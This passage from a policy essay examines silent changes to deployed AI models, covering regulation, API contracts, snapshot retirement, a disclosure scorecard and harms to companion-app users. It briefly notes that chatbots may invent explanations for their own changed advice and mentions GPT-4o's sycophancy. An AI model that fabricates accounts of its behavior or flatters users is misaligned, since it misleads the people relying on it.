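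Of these regimes, Regulation 156 comes closest to directly requiring notice to the person using the product. It covers changes to settings as well as code, whether or not they are substantial. An AI provider could follow much of the same approach, for example by showing a message when it changes the default thinking time. But cars receive updates as distinct packages that somebody has to install, while a chatbot can change on the provider's servers during a conversation. The regulation also doesn't give drivers a general right to keep the old software.

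### Four small changes to medical advice

Suppose a general chatbot tells 95% of users who describe the warning signs of a heart attack to get help at once. Over two months, the provider shortens its thinking time, adds an instruction to be brief, loosens a safety classifier and routes more questions to a smaller model. In separate tests, each change lowers the 95% rate by at most one percentage point. Together they lower it to 85%, because the smaller model tends to mention the danger late in its answers and the shorter answers often end before reaching it.

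The table shows how the regimes would apply to this chatbot and to the same software sold to hospitals for emergency triage, assuming the EU's high-risk rules are already in effect.

| Regime | General chatbot | Hospital triage version |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Not triggered | Triggered, unless the provider had planned for a figure as low as 85% |
| EU model documentation and Code of Practice | Probably not triggered | Probably not triggered |
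| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Probably not triggered | Probably not triggered |
| FDA device rules | Not triggered | Triggered, unless the FDA had approved a plan that allowed this |
| UN Regulation 156 | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The two versions differ because the EU's high-risk rules and the FDA's device rules depend on the purpose the provider intends. A general chatbot does not become a triage system or a medical device just because people ask it about chest pain every day. The same bad advice could therefore lead to a new review in a hospital but to no action in an app with far more users.

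For the triage version, the small steps would not protect the provider, because both regimes have a fixed baseline. Under the FDA's guidance on software changes, manufacturers should compare a modified device with the version the agency last cleared and consider the cumulative effect of changes since then. In the EU, the baseline is the initial conformity assessment. The provider could argue that the Act refers to "a change" and that none of the four changes was substantial alone. But if it had declared an accuracy of 95%, the system would no longer match that declaration, and the provider would have to correct the system and inform the hospital. A provider that compared each version only with the previous one could miss the decline.

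The model documentation could stay the same because all four changes are outside the main model's weights. The Code and the two state laws focus on large-scale dangers, whereas missed heart attacks, however serious, are separate incidents. California's training-data law might apply if a court treated the four updates as one, but the provider would have nothing new to disclose.

If the chatbot were part of a car's own software, Regulation 156 would require a notice for each of the four updates. The driver could receive four accurate messages about changes such as shorter answers and faster responses without learning that the medical advice had become worse. Advance notice of individual changes cannot describe a combined effect that nobody has measured. Abraham and Bucknall propose disclosure rules triggered by measured behavior as well as by individual changes.

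The problem is harder when several companies are involved. In a hypothetical case from CERRE, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system hasn't changed, but it may now work less well because the scores it receives mean something slightly different. No single system has undergone a substantial modification. The AI Act requires providers to monitor how their systems interact with other AI systems where relevant, so the alarm vendor might discover the fault. But to trace it, the vendor would need to know that the first vendor had updated its system.

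## What do API contracts and provider documentation promise about behavior?

Consumer law generally does not protect companies that build products on someone else's model, and AI laws seldom require anyone to notify them of changes. Their rights come mainly from the provider's contract and documentation. These are fairly precise about uptime and how long a model will remain available, but they promise very little about the quality of its answers.

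### What five providers promise

A service level agreement (SLA) is a contractual promise of measurable service quality, and the provider credits the customer's bill if it breaks that promise. The table covers SLAs and other published commitments on API access. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are cloud companies that host other developers' models as well as their own. Most entries for the four companies other than OpenAI come from 2025 versions of their documents, which they may have revised since.

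| Provider | Uptime | Speed | Notice of a model's retirement | Notice of reduced function | Output quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 99.9% for enterprise customers on premium tiers | Minimum speed for some older models | 6 months, 3 months or about 2 weeks, depending on the type of model | Email if an update "materially reduces" functionality | No measure, but the service must match its documentation |
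| Anthropic | 99.5% target on its Priority Tier | No figure | 60 days | Email when its terms change | No measure |
| Google Cloud | Varies by product | No figure | Retirement date for each stable model | 12 months before ending material functionality, unless something similar replaces it | No measure |
| Microsoft Azure | 99.9% | Target speed for some models | 60 days for generally available models | 12 months before removing a material feature | No measure |
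| Amazon Bedrock | 99.9% | No figure | 6 months | Notice of "any material changes" | No measure |

The promises about reduced function are weaker than they look. Anthropic emails customers when it revises its commercial terms and policies, but it can change Claude's behavior without revising them. Amazon's clause, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, covers material changes to "any Service". Amazon could argue that the service is Bedrock as a whole, so a decline in one of its many models is not a material change. Google can avoid giving 12 months' notice by offering a similar replacement, and would presumably count a newer Gemini model as one.

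### Uptime and speed

OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists 99.9% uptime for every model on a tier that costs more than standard processing. This allows 43.2 minutes of outage in a 30-day month. According to a footnote in another version of the page, OpenAI gives this service-level agreement only to enterprise customers.

On the same page, OpenAI promises a minimum speed for some models, such as "99% > 50 tokens per second" for GPT-5.5. It calculates this from the median request in each five-minute period, so the median apparently must exceed 50 tokens per second in 99% of those periods. If so, nearly half the requests in any period can be slower. The median can also miss the target in 86 of the 8,640 periods in a 30-day month, or for more than seven hours, without a breach. Microsoft's target for GPT-5.5 on Azure is 100 tokens per second. OpenAI lists no minimum speed for its GPT-6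 models.

Customers may also find it hard to check these promises. In *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that neither the API's responses nor the usage dashboard gave detailed figures on speed. An OpenAI employee replied that whether a customer has a speed guarantee depends on the contract, and that usually only larger customers have one.

Suppose an insurer pays $20,000 a month for a model to extract details from 200,000 claim letters, and its contract gives a 10% credit for any month when uptime is below 99.9%. One month, the service is down for an hour. Uptime is 99.86%, so the insurer gets $2,000 back, although the outage delayed only about 280 letters. The next month, the service never goes down and answers as fast as ever, but the share of letters it reads correctly falls from 95% to 92%. It misreads 6,000 more letters, and the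 insurer gets nothing back because the credit depends only on uptime.

A speed guarantee can even give a provider a reason to lower quality. Reducing a model's numerical precision often speeds up token generation, so a provider missing its speed target could meet it with a change that makes the answers worse.

### OpenAI's right to leave

Of the promises in the table, OpenAI's is the most specific about a service getting worse. In its standard *Services Agreement* for business customers, OpenAI agrees to email the customer if one of its updates "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days from receiving the email to give 30 days' written notice that it is leaving. ConductAtlas found that the version dated January 1, 2026 still included this right.

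The clause would clearly apply if OpenAI removed a feature such as image input. Whether "functionality" includes accuracy is much less clear, since a model that misreads more letters still performs the same function. The clause also covers only updates, so it may not cover a fault or a change not attributed to an update. It does not require OpenAI to send the email before the update takes effect. Five business days is very little time for the insurer to test the updated model, have people check its answers and arrange a replacement.

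Leaving could also be expensive, because under the agreement all unpaid minimum commitments become due immediately if the contract ends for any reason other than "termination by Customer for cause". If the insurer had committed to spend $240,000 over a year and had paid $100,000, OpenAI could demand the remaining $140,000. The insurer would argue that a material reduction in the service counts as cause. OpenAI could reply that "cause" means a breach of contract, and that the agreement lets it update its services.

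The insurer might do better to rely on OpenAI's warranty that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". If a decline breaches that warranty and OpenAI does not fix it within 30 days of written notice, the customer can terminate for cause. API documentation mostly describes features, not how often a model is right. But in 2025 OpenAI told developers on its model pages that snapshots let them lock in a version to keep its performance and behavior consistent. A customer who could show that a snapshot had become much worse would have a serious argument that the service no longer matched its documentation. OpenAI would point to its other statements that infrastructure changes can affect a snapshot's output.

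Apart from that warranty, OpenAI provides its services "as is". It does not guarantee that they will meet the customer's expectations or that it will correct defects, and it makes the customer responsible for checking whether the output is accurate. It can change beta services at any time without notice, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude all warranties for them. In most cases neither side can recover lost profits, and OpenAI's liability cannot exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

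Anthropic's customers can leave more easily because its commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let them terminate for convenience at any time, without proving that anything got worse. Anthropic can also terminate for convenience, but it must give 30 days' notice, half the notice it gives before retiring a model.

### What pinning a snapshot fixes

Developers can pin a snapshot by calling its exact identifier instead of an alias. This usually keeps the weights the same, but the provider can still change the serving infrastructure. For example, a pinned model can start refusing requests it used to answer if the provider puts a stricter safety classifier in front of it.

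A model's behavior can also depend on which company hosts it. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's models on Azure, but OpenAI's own API does not have the same filter. Most hosts of open-weight models don't disclose the numerical precision they use, so a customer who pins the published version of such a model cannot tell whether the host has lowered its precision.

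Paying more does not necessarily prevent changes to the software around a model. Under OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, large customers buy capacity in advance for "one specific model snapshot". OpenAI guarantees the uptime and speed of that capacity, but not that its classifiers and serving software will stay the same.

Aliases are less stable by design. Abraham and Bucknall quote Google's documentation for an auto-updated Gemini alias, which "always points to the latest stable model". In 2026, a developer reported on OpenAI's developer forum that non-English voice agents performed worse with the alias `gpt-realtime-mini` than with its October 2025 snapshot. Pinning the snapshot would have helped only briefly, because OpenAI shut it down on July 23.

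### What happens when a snapshot is retired

When a provider retires a snapshot, its users have to accept a change in behavior. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months for specialized variants and image models. For previews, it may give as little as two weeks. It can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it. Developers can also look up a model's shutdown date through the API, so their software can warn them automatically.

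OpenAI has not always met these notice periods. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI promises at least six for generally available models like these. It gave no safety or compliance reason in its announcement. A developer complained in a forum thread that the shutdown came "without required notice".

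OpenAI can also change the policy itself. Its August 2026 version applied the three-month minimum only to "specialized variants" of generally available models. By November the company had added image generation models to that category, and on November 10 it gave users of `gpt-image-2` three months' notice, compared with the six months it had given users of older image models in June. A customer who had planned around the earlier policy would have had half the time they expected. Companies that need a fixed notice period would be safer with one written into their contract.

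An alias does not necessarily outlast the snapshot behind it. In *Clarification needed*, another forum thread, a developer asked whether the alias `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after its only snapshot shut down in December 2026, and whether switching to the alias was a safe way to migrate. OpenAI's August list named only the snapshot, but its November list shows the alias shutting down on the same day. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google has instead sent requests for the old model to its successor. A shutdown is hard to miss because it breaks the customer's software, but a redirect keeps the software running and may change its behavior without the customer noticing.

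OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both their current model and its recommended replacement, and to compare outputs, speed and cost before switching. However, the recommended replacement may change during the notice period. For GPT-5, OpenAI first recommended GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who had finished testing GPT-5.5 in the summer would have had to decide whether to start again. OpenAI also scheduled its testing tool, Evals, to shut down on November 30, and it directs customers to Promptfoo instead.

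Model retirements are harder on customers with fine-tuned models. OpenAI retires these models together with the base models they came from, and from January 6, 2027, existing customers will be unable to create new fine-tuned models through its self-service platform. A company that has trained its own version of GPT-4.1 will lose it on January 14 and will have to get similar behavior from a new model in some other way.

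Some customers can keep using a model after its developer's shutdown date. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to developers who want to do this, and cloud companies sometimes keep a model longer than its developer does. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, Amazon Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own API. But moving to another host can itself change the model's behavior. Cloud companies also don't always provide a deprecation period. In 2025 Microsoft warned that some Azure models had only a retirement date.

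ChatGPT subscribers get much less notice than API customers. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, 15 days later. Developers could keep using it in the API for another 11 months.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall compared how well companies document changes after release. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine developers that serve their own models through an API and seven hosts, such as Amazon Bedrock and Together AI. It has 29 questions for the developers, on subjects such as version names, changelogs, deprecation and safety evaluations, and four separate questions for the hosts.

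One rater scored all nine companies using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. Where a document had changed, the rater used archived copies from up to a year earlier. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not independently rescore the companies. Whenever all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample.

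The developers averaged 16.4 of 37 possible points. Meta had the fewest with 8 and OpenAI the most with 23. Cohere had 22, but two questions about chatbots did not apply to it, so its share of the available points was slightly higher than OpenAI's (62.9% against 62.2%). Results on individual questions are more informative than these totals:

| What the company does | Number of companies |
|---|---|
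| Uses version numbers or dates in API identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Maintains release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Describes changes in the behavior of existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |
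| Lets outsiders verify that the API serves the model it evaluated | 0 of 9 |

The count for behavior changes is uncertain because the paper gives "four of nine" in words but 3/9 in the code beside them. Either way, most developers announce new models more reliably than changes to old ones. The gap between the first and third rows also matters to customers because four of the nine companies use identifiers that look fixed but don't document that customers can rely on them.

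Seven of the nine developers publish quantitative safety results, so the last row does not reflect a lack of testing. It reflects how hard it is to connect those results to the model customers get. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports tests of `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the card does not specify which snapshot produced which result. Anthropic comes closest, because it names the snapshot it evaluated for Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, and customers still have to trust that the API serves the named snapshot. A stronger link is possible, since the host Replicate identifies each version by a code computed from its contents.

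The totals deserve some caution. A second rater might have judged borderline cases differently, and nobody has measured how often two raters would agree. The questions cover different things, so a company can earn points for long deprecation notice without disclosing anything about behavior. Meta restricted access to its API for part of the study, which made some of its practices impossible to check and may have lowered its score. The scorecard also measures what companies disclose, not how often they change their models, so a company with a high score could still make more silent changes than one with a low score.

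### May customers test the service?

A customer who suspects a decline needs to test the model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of nine developers have terms that may restrict such testing. Of the six, only Cohere mentions benchmarking directly, prohibiting use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", though it is also one of the companies that disclose the most. The host Together AI has a similar ban.

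The other five developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict the use of their services to build competing products. Abraham and Bucknall argue that such clauses could plausibly extend to benchmarking. That may be true for a rival AI company. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was reportedly among Anthropic's concerns.

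The argument is much weaker for an ordinary customer. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* prohibits using output to develop competing AI models, but an insurer that checks whether a model still reads letters correctly isn't developing a model. OpenAI could hardly object to such a test, since its documentation recommends comparing models before switching. "Six of nine" is therefore best read as the number of companies whose terms might discourage independent researchers or rivals, not the number that prohibit customers from checking what they have bought.

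Uncertainty can still deter people from testing or publishing, because a provider that disagrees with their reading of the terms can cut off their access. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for good-faith benchmarking done for governance, auditing or academic research. But they suggest limiting it to testers without commercial motives, so a company gathering evidence for a refund might not qualify.

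### Clauses a business could negotiate

Large customers can sometimes change the standard terms. The US government's version of OpenAI's agreement, which its purchasing agency approved in April 2026, adds a proportional refund if OpenAI discontinues a service the government has paid for. It also omits the sentence that makes unpaid commitments due when a contract ends. Some of the other changes reflect federal purchasing law. But the government's version keeps the five-day limit and contains no measure of output quality.

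A contract that did measure quality could begin with an acceptance test. Before signing, the insurer would run 2,000 old claim letters with known answers through the model and record the snapshot, prompt and settings. If the model read 95% correctly, that figure would become the baseline. The provider should not see the letters in advance, because it could tune the model to them. A neutral third party could instead keep a copy in case of a dispute. The contract should expressly permit this testing and let the insurer use the results as evidence.

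The insurer would repeat the test every month, and the contract would set a regression threshold, the largest drop the provider may leave uncorrected. With a threshold of two percentage points, an unchanged model would fail by chance about once in 500 tests, while a model that had fallen to 92% would fail about 90% of the time. With only 200 letters, an unchanged model would fail nearly one test in five. A second test before any penalty would guard against false alarms. If the model failed that test too, the provider would have to restore the quality or pay a credit that grew with the decline.

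Like the EU's conformity standard for consumers, this clause depends on the result, not the cause. Providers can reasonably object that they serve many customers from the same machines and cannot freeze the whole system for one of them, and that a safety filter that protects everyone might make a particular customer's results slightly worse. In such cases, the contract could let the customer leave but not require the provider to pay a credit.

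Advance notice should cover changes that pinning a model version doesn't prevent. The provider might promise 30 days' notice before it changes a pinned model's precision, classifiers, routing or default settings. It would have to report emergency or accidental changes within two business days of making or discovering them.

Parallel running would give the insurer access to both the old and new versions for, say, 60 days. The insurer could then put the same letters through both and keep using the old one if the new one did worse. OpenAI's notice periods already allow this when it replaces a model, if the successor is available by then. Parallel running is harder for a classifier or serving software, because a provider usually replaces these for all customers at once. It would also cost more, since the provider would have to keep both versions in service.

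The right to leave should last long enough to be useful. The insurer could ask for 60 days to leave after a failed test, instead of five business days from an email that may never arrive. The provider should also refund any unused prepayment and waive the rest of the insurer's minimum commitment. Without those terms, the insurer might have to pay for the old service and a replacement at the same time.

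Small developers who accept the standard terms online are unlikely to get any of these clauses. They can still run the same test every month, and they can avoid annual spending commitments so that they can switch providers without paying for a service they no longer use.

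## Should providers disclose changes that no single release introduced?

A large customer can bargain for notice of changes, but most users have to accept the provider's standard terms, so whether they hear about a change depends on whether providers owe notice to everyone. The case for such a duty is fairly strong when the provider planned the change. It is less obvious when no single release introduced the change, because nobody decided to make it and the provider may know little more than the users who complain.

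### How an unseen change makes trust misplaced

Regular users of an AI system learn where they can rely on it. After a coding agent has written correct database queries for months, a programmer may stop checking its queries but still read every line that handles dates. That is a sensible way to save time as long as the agent stays the same. If it gets worse at queries and nobody tells her, she will keep skipping a check she now needs.

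Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the underlying problem "update opacity", which occurs when even experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Tools that explain a single answer do not solve this problem, because they examine only the current version. Hatherley cites experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which an updated model behaved in ways users did not expect, and people working with it performed much worse until they relearned when to trust it.

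Ferrario and Hatherley extend the idea from the model to the system around it, and show how a change can leave nobody accountable. In their hypothetical example, hospitals use an AI system to decide which stroke patients to transfer to a specialist center. The provider retrains the system after an upgrade to the hospitals' scanners. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the advice for some elderly patients changes. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the change keeps a patient under observation when they should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor could have known about the change.

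An unattributed change does not quite fit the definition of update opacity, since there may be no update to explain. But users' trust is misplaced for the same reason, and they are worse off than users who hear of an update, who at least know to start checking again even if the provider cannot say why the answers differ.

Hatherley considers the objection that human experts also change their advice without notice, and replies that a doctor can explain the difference when asked and that one AI system affects far more decisions than one doctor does. A chatbot will also answer if a user asks why its advice has changed, but it usually has no access to its earlier version, so it may invent the explanation. The argument from scale is stronger. A doctor's new habit affects that doctor's patients, while a change in a popular chatbot can affect millions of people on the same day.

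### What users cannot find out for themselves

A provider can run the same tasks every week, look up which configuration answered each request and compare conversations across thousands of users, while a subscriber sees only their own. Even researchers have trouble tracking changes from outside. Naito's *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) covers only reactions from the first 48 hours after GPT-5's launch, because OpenAI was changing the model's system prompt and settings without public documentation. Over a longer period, nobody outside the company could have told which version people were reacting to.

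This matters most when a subscription renews. A month of ordinary use is far too little to reveal a small decline, and the service's name and price have not changed, so the subscriber pays for another month based on what the service used to be.

Users who notice a change may misidentify it. Many people who missed GPT-4o complained that newer models had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested three OpenAI models on 14 emotionally difficult conversations and scored 2,100 responses. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.7 to 8.8 out of 10. But GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis (9.2 against 8.4) and somewhat more likely to give advice that should be left to a professional.

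The evidence is limited. The researchers scored the responses with their own company's automated tool, and they tested the smallest GPT-5 model, not the one most subscribers had complained about. Users may also have missed a warmth that the scoring did not measure. Still, people can plausibly feel a change without knowing what it is, and in this case they overlooked the difference most relevant to their safety.

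### When the service is a companion

For people who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner, a change in its personality can be a serious loss. The best-studied case is Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind it to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere without alerting them, and companions that had flirted the day before began suggesting a change of subject.

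De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. The share of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, and the share mentioning refunds rose from 0.1% to 3.3%. People who post on Reddit are probably more attached or more upset than the average user, but negativity did not rise like this in a matching period in 2022.

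GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but its removal from ChatGPT in August 2025 caused a similar reaction. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 protest posts on X. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so these percentages describe the protesters, not ChatGPT's users as a whole. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Replika's change provoked stronger signs of loss than OpenAI's switch to GPT-5, as one would expect, since people join Replika for companionship. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a small study of people with AI companions, found that participants considered changes by the companies more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public.

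*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, covering 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms. In Reddit communities devoted to those platforms, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased as soon as a disruption began. The average effect is probably larger than it would be for changes in general, because the researchers included changes that left users with some access only if they had already provoked a documented negative reaction.

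These studies establish that changes can hurt people, but not that the lack of notice causes the harm. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before it withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, and by Wu's count in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the protest grew larger than it had been in August. Do and colleagues rated how badly the company communicated in each event and how little it helped users with the transition. Of the two, they highlight poor transition help as a factor linked to worse immediate reactions. But they also cite an experiment in which a warning before the end of an AI interaction reduced feelings of loss, especially among the most attached. Notice probably helps companion users somewhat, but much less than keeping the companion would.

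### Objections to a duty

Providers cannot disclose changes they don't know about, and they may be unable to explain a shift they have noticed. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that current methods can show that two versions of a model differ inside but cannot fully establish why their behavior differs. This is a good reason not to require providers to give a cause, but a weaker reason for them to say nothing, because they can measure an effect without understanding it. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a model's rate of advising urgent medical help when it is needed falls from 90% to 20%, and users would want to know about that immediately, whatever the explanation.

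A more practical worry is that people will ignore the notices. In a 2014 study, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to 90 software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the license agreement. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 98% of participants joined a fictitious social network without noticing that its terms required them to give up their first-born child. Interruptions work better if they are rare and usually right. In a 2013 study of browser warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that Firefox users continued past only about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings, while Chrome users continued past 70% of security certificate warnings, which often appeared on harmless sites.

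Unnecessary notices can do harm. De Freitas and colleagues asked users of AI companions to imagine an update that left their companion unchanged. Users who also read that they could go back to the earlier version expected to mourn more than those who did not (16.2 against 8.5 on a 100-point scale), perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change. A duty to announce everything would be a mistake. But a log can be useful even if few subscribers read it, because developers, journalists and researchers can check it and warn others. Notices inside the product should be much rarer. Even then they have limits, since many Claude Code users kept the lower effort setting after a dialog told them about it.

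Details about safeguards could help people evade them. If a provider publishes the phrases that trigger a filter, attackers will avoid those phrases. Even labeling each blocked request lets attackers know when to try different wording. The provider can reduce this risk by disclosing that a filter has become stricter, and which legitimate uses it may affect, without describing how the filter detects misuse. Some risk remains, so a provider should be able to delay a notice about a safeguard or make it less specific. It should not be able to hide a drop in coding quality by calling it a safety matter.

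Urgency is a good argument against requiring advance notice of every change. OpenAI was right to start reducing GPT-4o's sycophancy on a Sunday night without first emailing its users. But a provider can make an urgent fix and explain it the next day. Many safety measures are also less urgent. In October 2025, for example, the companion app Character.AI told minors that they would lose open-ended chat in late November. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) notes that some users still found the ban extremely distressing, even though it was meant to protect them.

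Protecting trade secrets is a weaker objection to disclosure. A rival could learn something from the exact wording of a system prompt or the way a provider routes requests, but very little from a statement that answers to long coding tasks have become less reliable since March. Rivals can also test the service themselves. They might infer from the statement that the provider is short of chips, or time their advertising to take advantage of the decline. Disclosure may therefore embarrass the provider, but customers have a legitimate interest in knowing that a service they pay for has become worse.

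Most updates are improvements, and users may not want to hear about each one, but a better model can still make its user worse off. Suppose a coding agent handles 80 of 100 kinds of task correctly, and its user has learned to check the other 20. An update raises the total to 85, but 8 of the 15 remaining failures are among the 80 kinds she doesn't check. She used to catch every mistake, and now she misses those in eight kinds of task. Users of AI companions may also disagree about what counts as an improvement. De Freitas and colleagues found that even better language skills slightly increased the mourning people expected to feel, from 13.9 to 21.4. The need for notice depends on whether a change disrupts what people rely on, not on whether the average score rises or falls.

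### Can competition and reputation do the job?

Someone who trusts the market can answer much of the case for a duty to disclose. Most subscribers pay by the month and can try a competitor the same afternoon, so a provider that lets its service decline risks losing them. Users compare their experiences in public, and independent monitors are inexpensive to run. Companies have also reversed changes without a law forcing them to. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of the first protests in 2025, and Anthropic restored Claude Code's higher effort setting. Replika gave users who had joined before February 2023 the option to return to their original companions about seven weeks after changing them.

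The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a further reason for optimism in 1981. If buyers can verify what sellers tell them, the seller with the best product will publish its results. The next best will then publish too, to avoid looking worse than it is, and eventually buyers will take silence as a bad sign. On this view, providers of stable services will advertise their stability, and a legal duty would only fix one kind of notice in law while companies are still learning what customers find useful.

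This is convincing for changes that people can see, such as the disappearance of GPT-4o or a Replika that stopped flirting. But customers cannot punish a provider for a three-point decline they cannot detect. Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning also depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the relevant information. When a provider is silent about an unattributed change, customers cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never checked.

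A provider that discloses its problems voluntarily can put itself at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic published a detailed account of what had gone wrong with Claude Code, and the plaintiff in *Pascual* now relies on the company's admissions. A competitor that investigated or published less would have given him less evidence to use. A disclosure duty that applied to every provider would reduce that disadvantage. Leaving a service can also be harder than its monthly price suggests, for individuals as well as businesses. Lai quotes a user for whom a companion called Rui could not exist without GPT-4o. Such users tend to protest instead of leaving, which works only if enough others join them.

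### Disclosing, monitoring and correcting

"A duty to disclose" can mean several things, and they differ greatly in what they would require after an unattributed change.

The least demanding duty is to disclose what the provider already knows. This takes little effort, and the main arguments against it concern timing and detail. It would have covered OpenAI's deliberate cuts to thinking time in January 2026, and the accidental one once the company discovered it. But it does almost nothing about changes that nobody has measured, and it gives providers a reason not to test for them, since they would have to disclose any they found.

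A duty to monitor removes that advantage. The provider would have to test the live service regularly and compare the results with a fixed baseline. A large company can afford these tests far more easily than its users can. A weekly test that could detect a three-point decline would need roughly 3,000 tasks and cost $300 at ten cents a task. For a small host with dozens of models, this could be a burden, so the duty should depend on how many people use a service and how much harm a decline could do.

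Even good monitoring will miss some changes. A test that starts a new session for each task, for example, would never have triggered the caching bug in Claude Code, which occurred only after a session had been idle. Fixed tasks also cannot reveal a decline that comes from users' changing habits, such as the longer sessions and extra tools that affected Codex. To find these problems, a provider has to look at real use, for example by counting how often people undo the agent's work, which raises privacy concerns. A provider therefore cannot reasonably be required to detect every shift, but it can be required to look where its users are likely to be harmed and to investigate when many of them report the same problem.

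A duty to correct or compensate is attractive for unattributed changes because it does not depend on knowing the cause, but it is hard to decide what users were entitled to. If a chatbot has fallen below the standard that the provider advertised, the provider should restore it or refund part of the price. If there was no such standard, a duty to restore the best past performance would go too far. A lucky combination of settings might make a service unusually good for one month, and the provider would then owe that level indefinitely. To avoid that risk, the provider might not run experiments that could have helped everyone.

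Compensating paying subscribers with a small automatic credit makes sense after a large or long decline, but a credit cannot repair a bad medical decision or bring back a companion. Of the posts in Wu's study that made a specific demand, 46% called for accountability, which included explaining major changes and acknowledging their effects. Only about 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy. A language model classified the demands, and Wu had not yet checked how reliably it did so. The posts also came from people campaigning to keep a model, so customers who had paid for a faulty coding agent might well care more about the money.

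Providers first have to monitor for unattributed changes, because otherwise they may not know there is anything to disclose. Once a provider has good evidence of a substantial shift, it should say what changed for users and since when, and admit that it does not know why. It should then correct the problem if the service has fallen below what it promised or what the law requires.

### Why individual consent rarely works

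Telling users about a change doesn't give them a say in it. A patient can refuse a treatment and the doctor doesn't give it, but a chatbot subscriber can refuse an update only if the provider keeps the old system running. If every user could accept or reject each change separately, the provider would soon have too many versions to maintain. Some refusals, such as declining a filter against malware, would also endanger other people.

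Consent is practical when a change affects a setting that each user can control. Anthropic, for example, could have left existing Claude Code users at high effort and asked whether they wanted to switch. Consent is much less practical for changes to shared hardware or for a new safety classifier. It is impossible for an unattributed change, because nobody proposes the change and users never have a chance to refuse it. Treating continued use as consent does not help if users don't know anything has changed.

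Other rights can protect some of the same interests. A right to leave is a fair substitute if users learn of the change in time, can take their work with them and have a comparable service to move to. Casual subscribers usually meet these conditions. People who have paid in advance also need a refund for the unused period, or they lose that money by leaving.

Users who leave a companion service may lose the companion they wanted to keep. Chinese rules that took effect on July 15, 2026, require services that simulate human personalities to give notice of termination and let users copy their data. Several companies restricted or retired users' companions before the rules took effect. Users who had saved their conversations tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere, but Yuan, Wang and colleagues found in *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) that the records did not necessarily bring back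 the shared memories or the familiar way of talking.

Access to the old version comes closer to what these users want. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, users imagined that an update had made their companion cold and distant. The option to go back reduced expected mourning from 50.6 to 39.0, which was still far above the 16.2 among people who had the same option and an unchanged companion. A real update could have a different effect.

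Old versions also carry risks. In one of Keeman and Keeman's test conversations, involving a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognizing the crisis early on, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. A provider can reasonably withdraw a dangerous model even if some users prefer it. Sometimes there is also no exact old version to offer. According to Wu, OpenAI never published a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew, and the newest snapshot developers can call is from November 2024.

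A provider may be unable to reverse a change in behavior that it can't trace to a cause. The model's weights may be the same as before, and if nobody knows what else changed, the provider can't tell what to restore. It can still let people leave with a refund, as long as it tells them about the change while they can still claim one.

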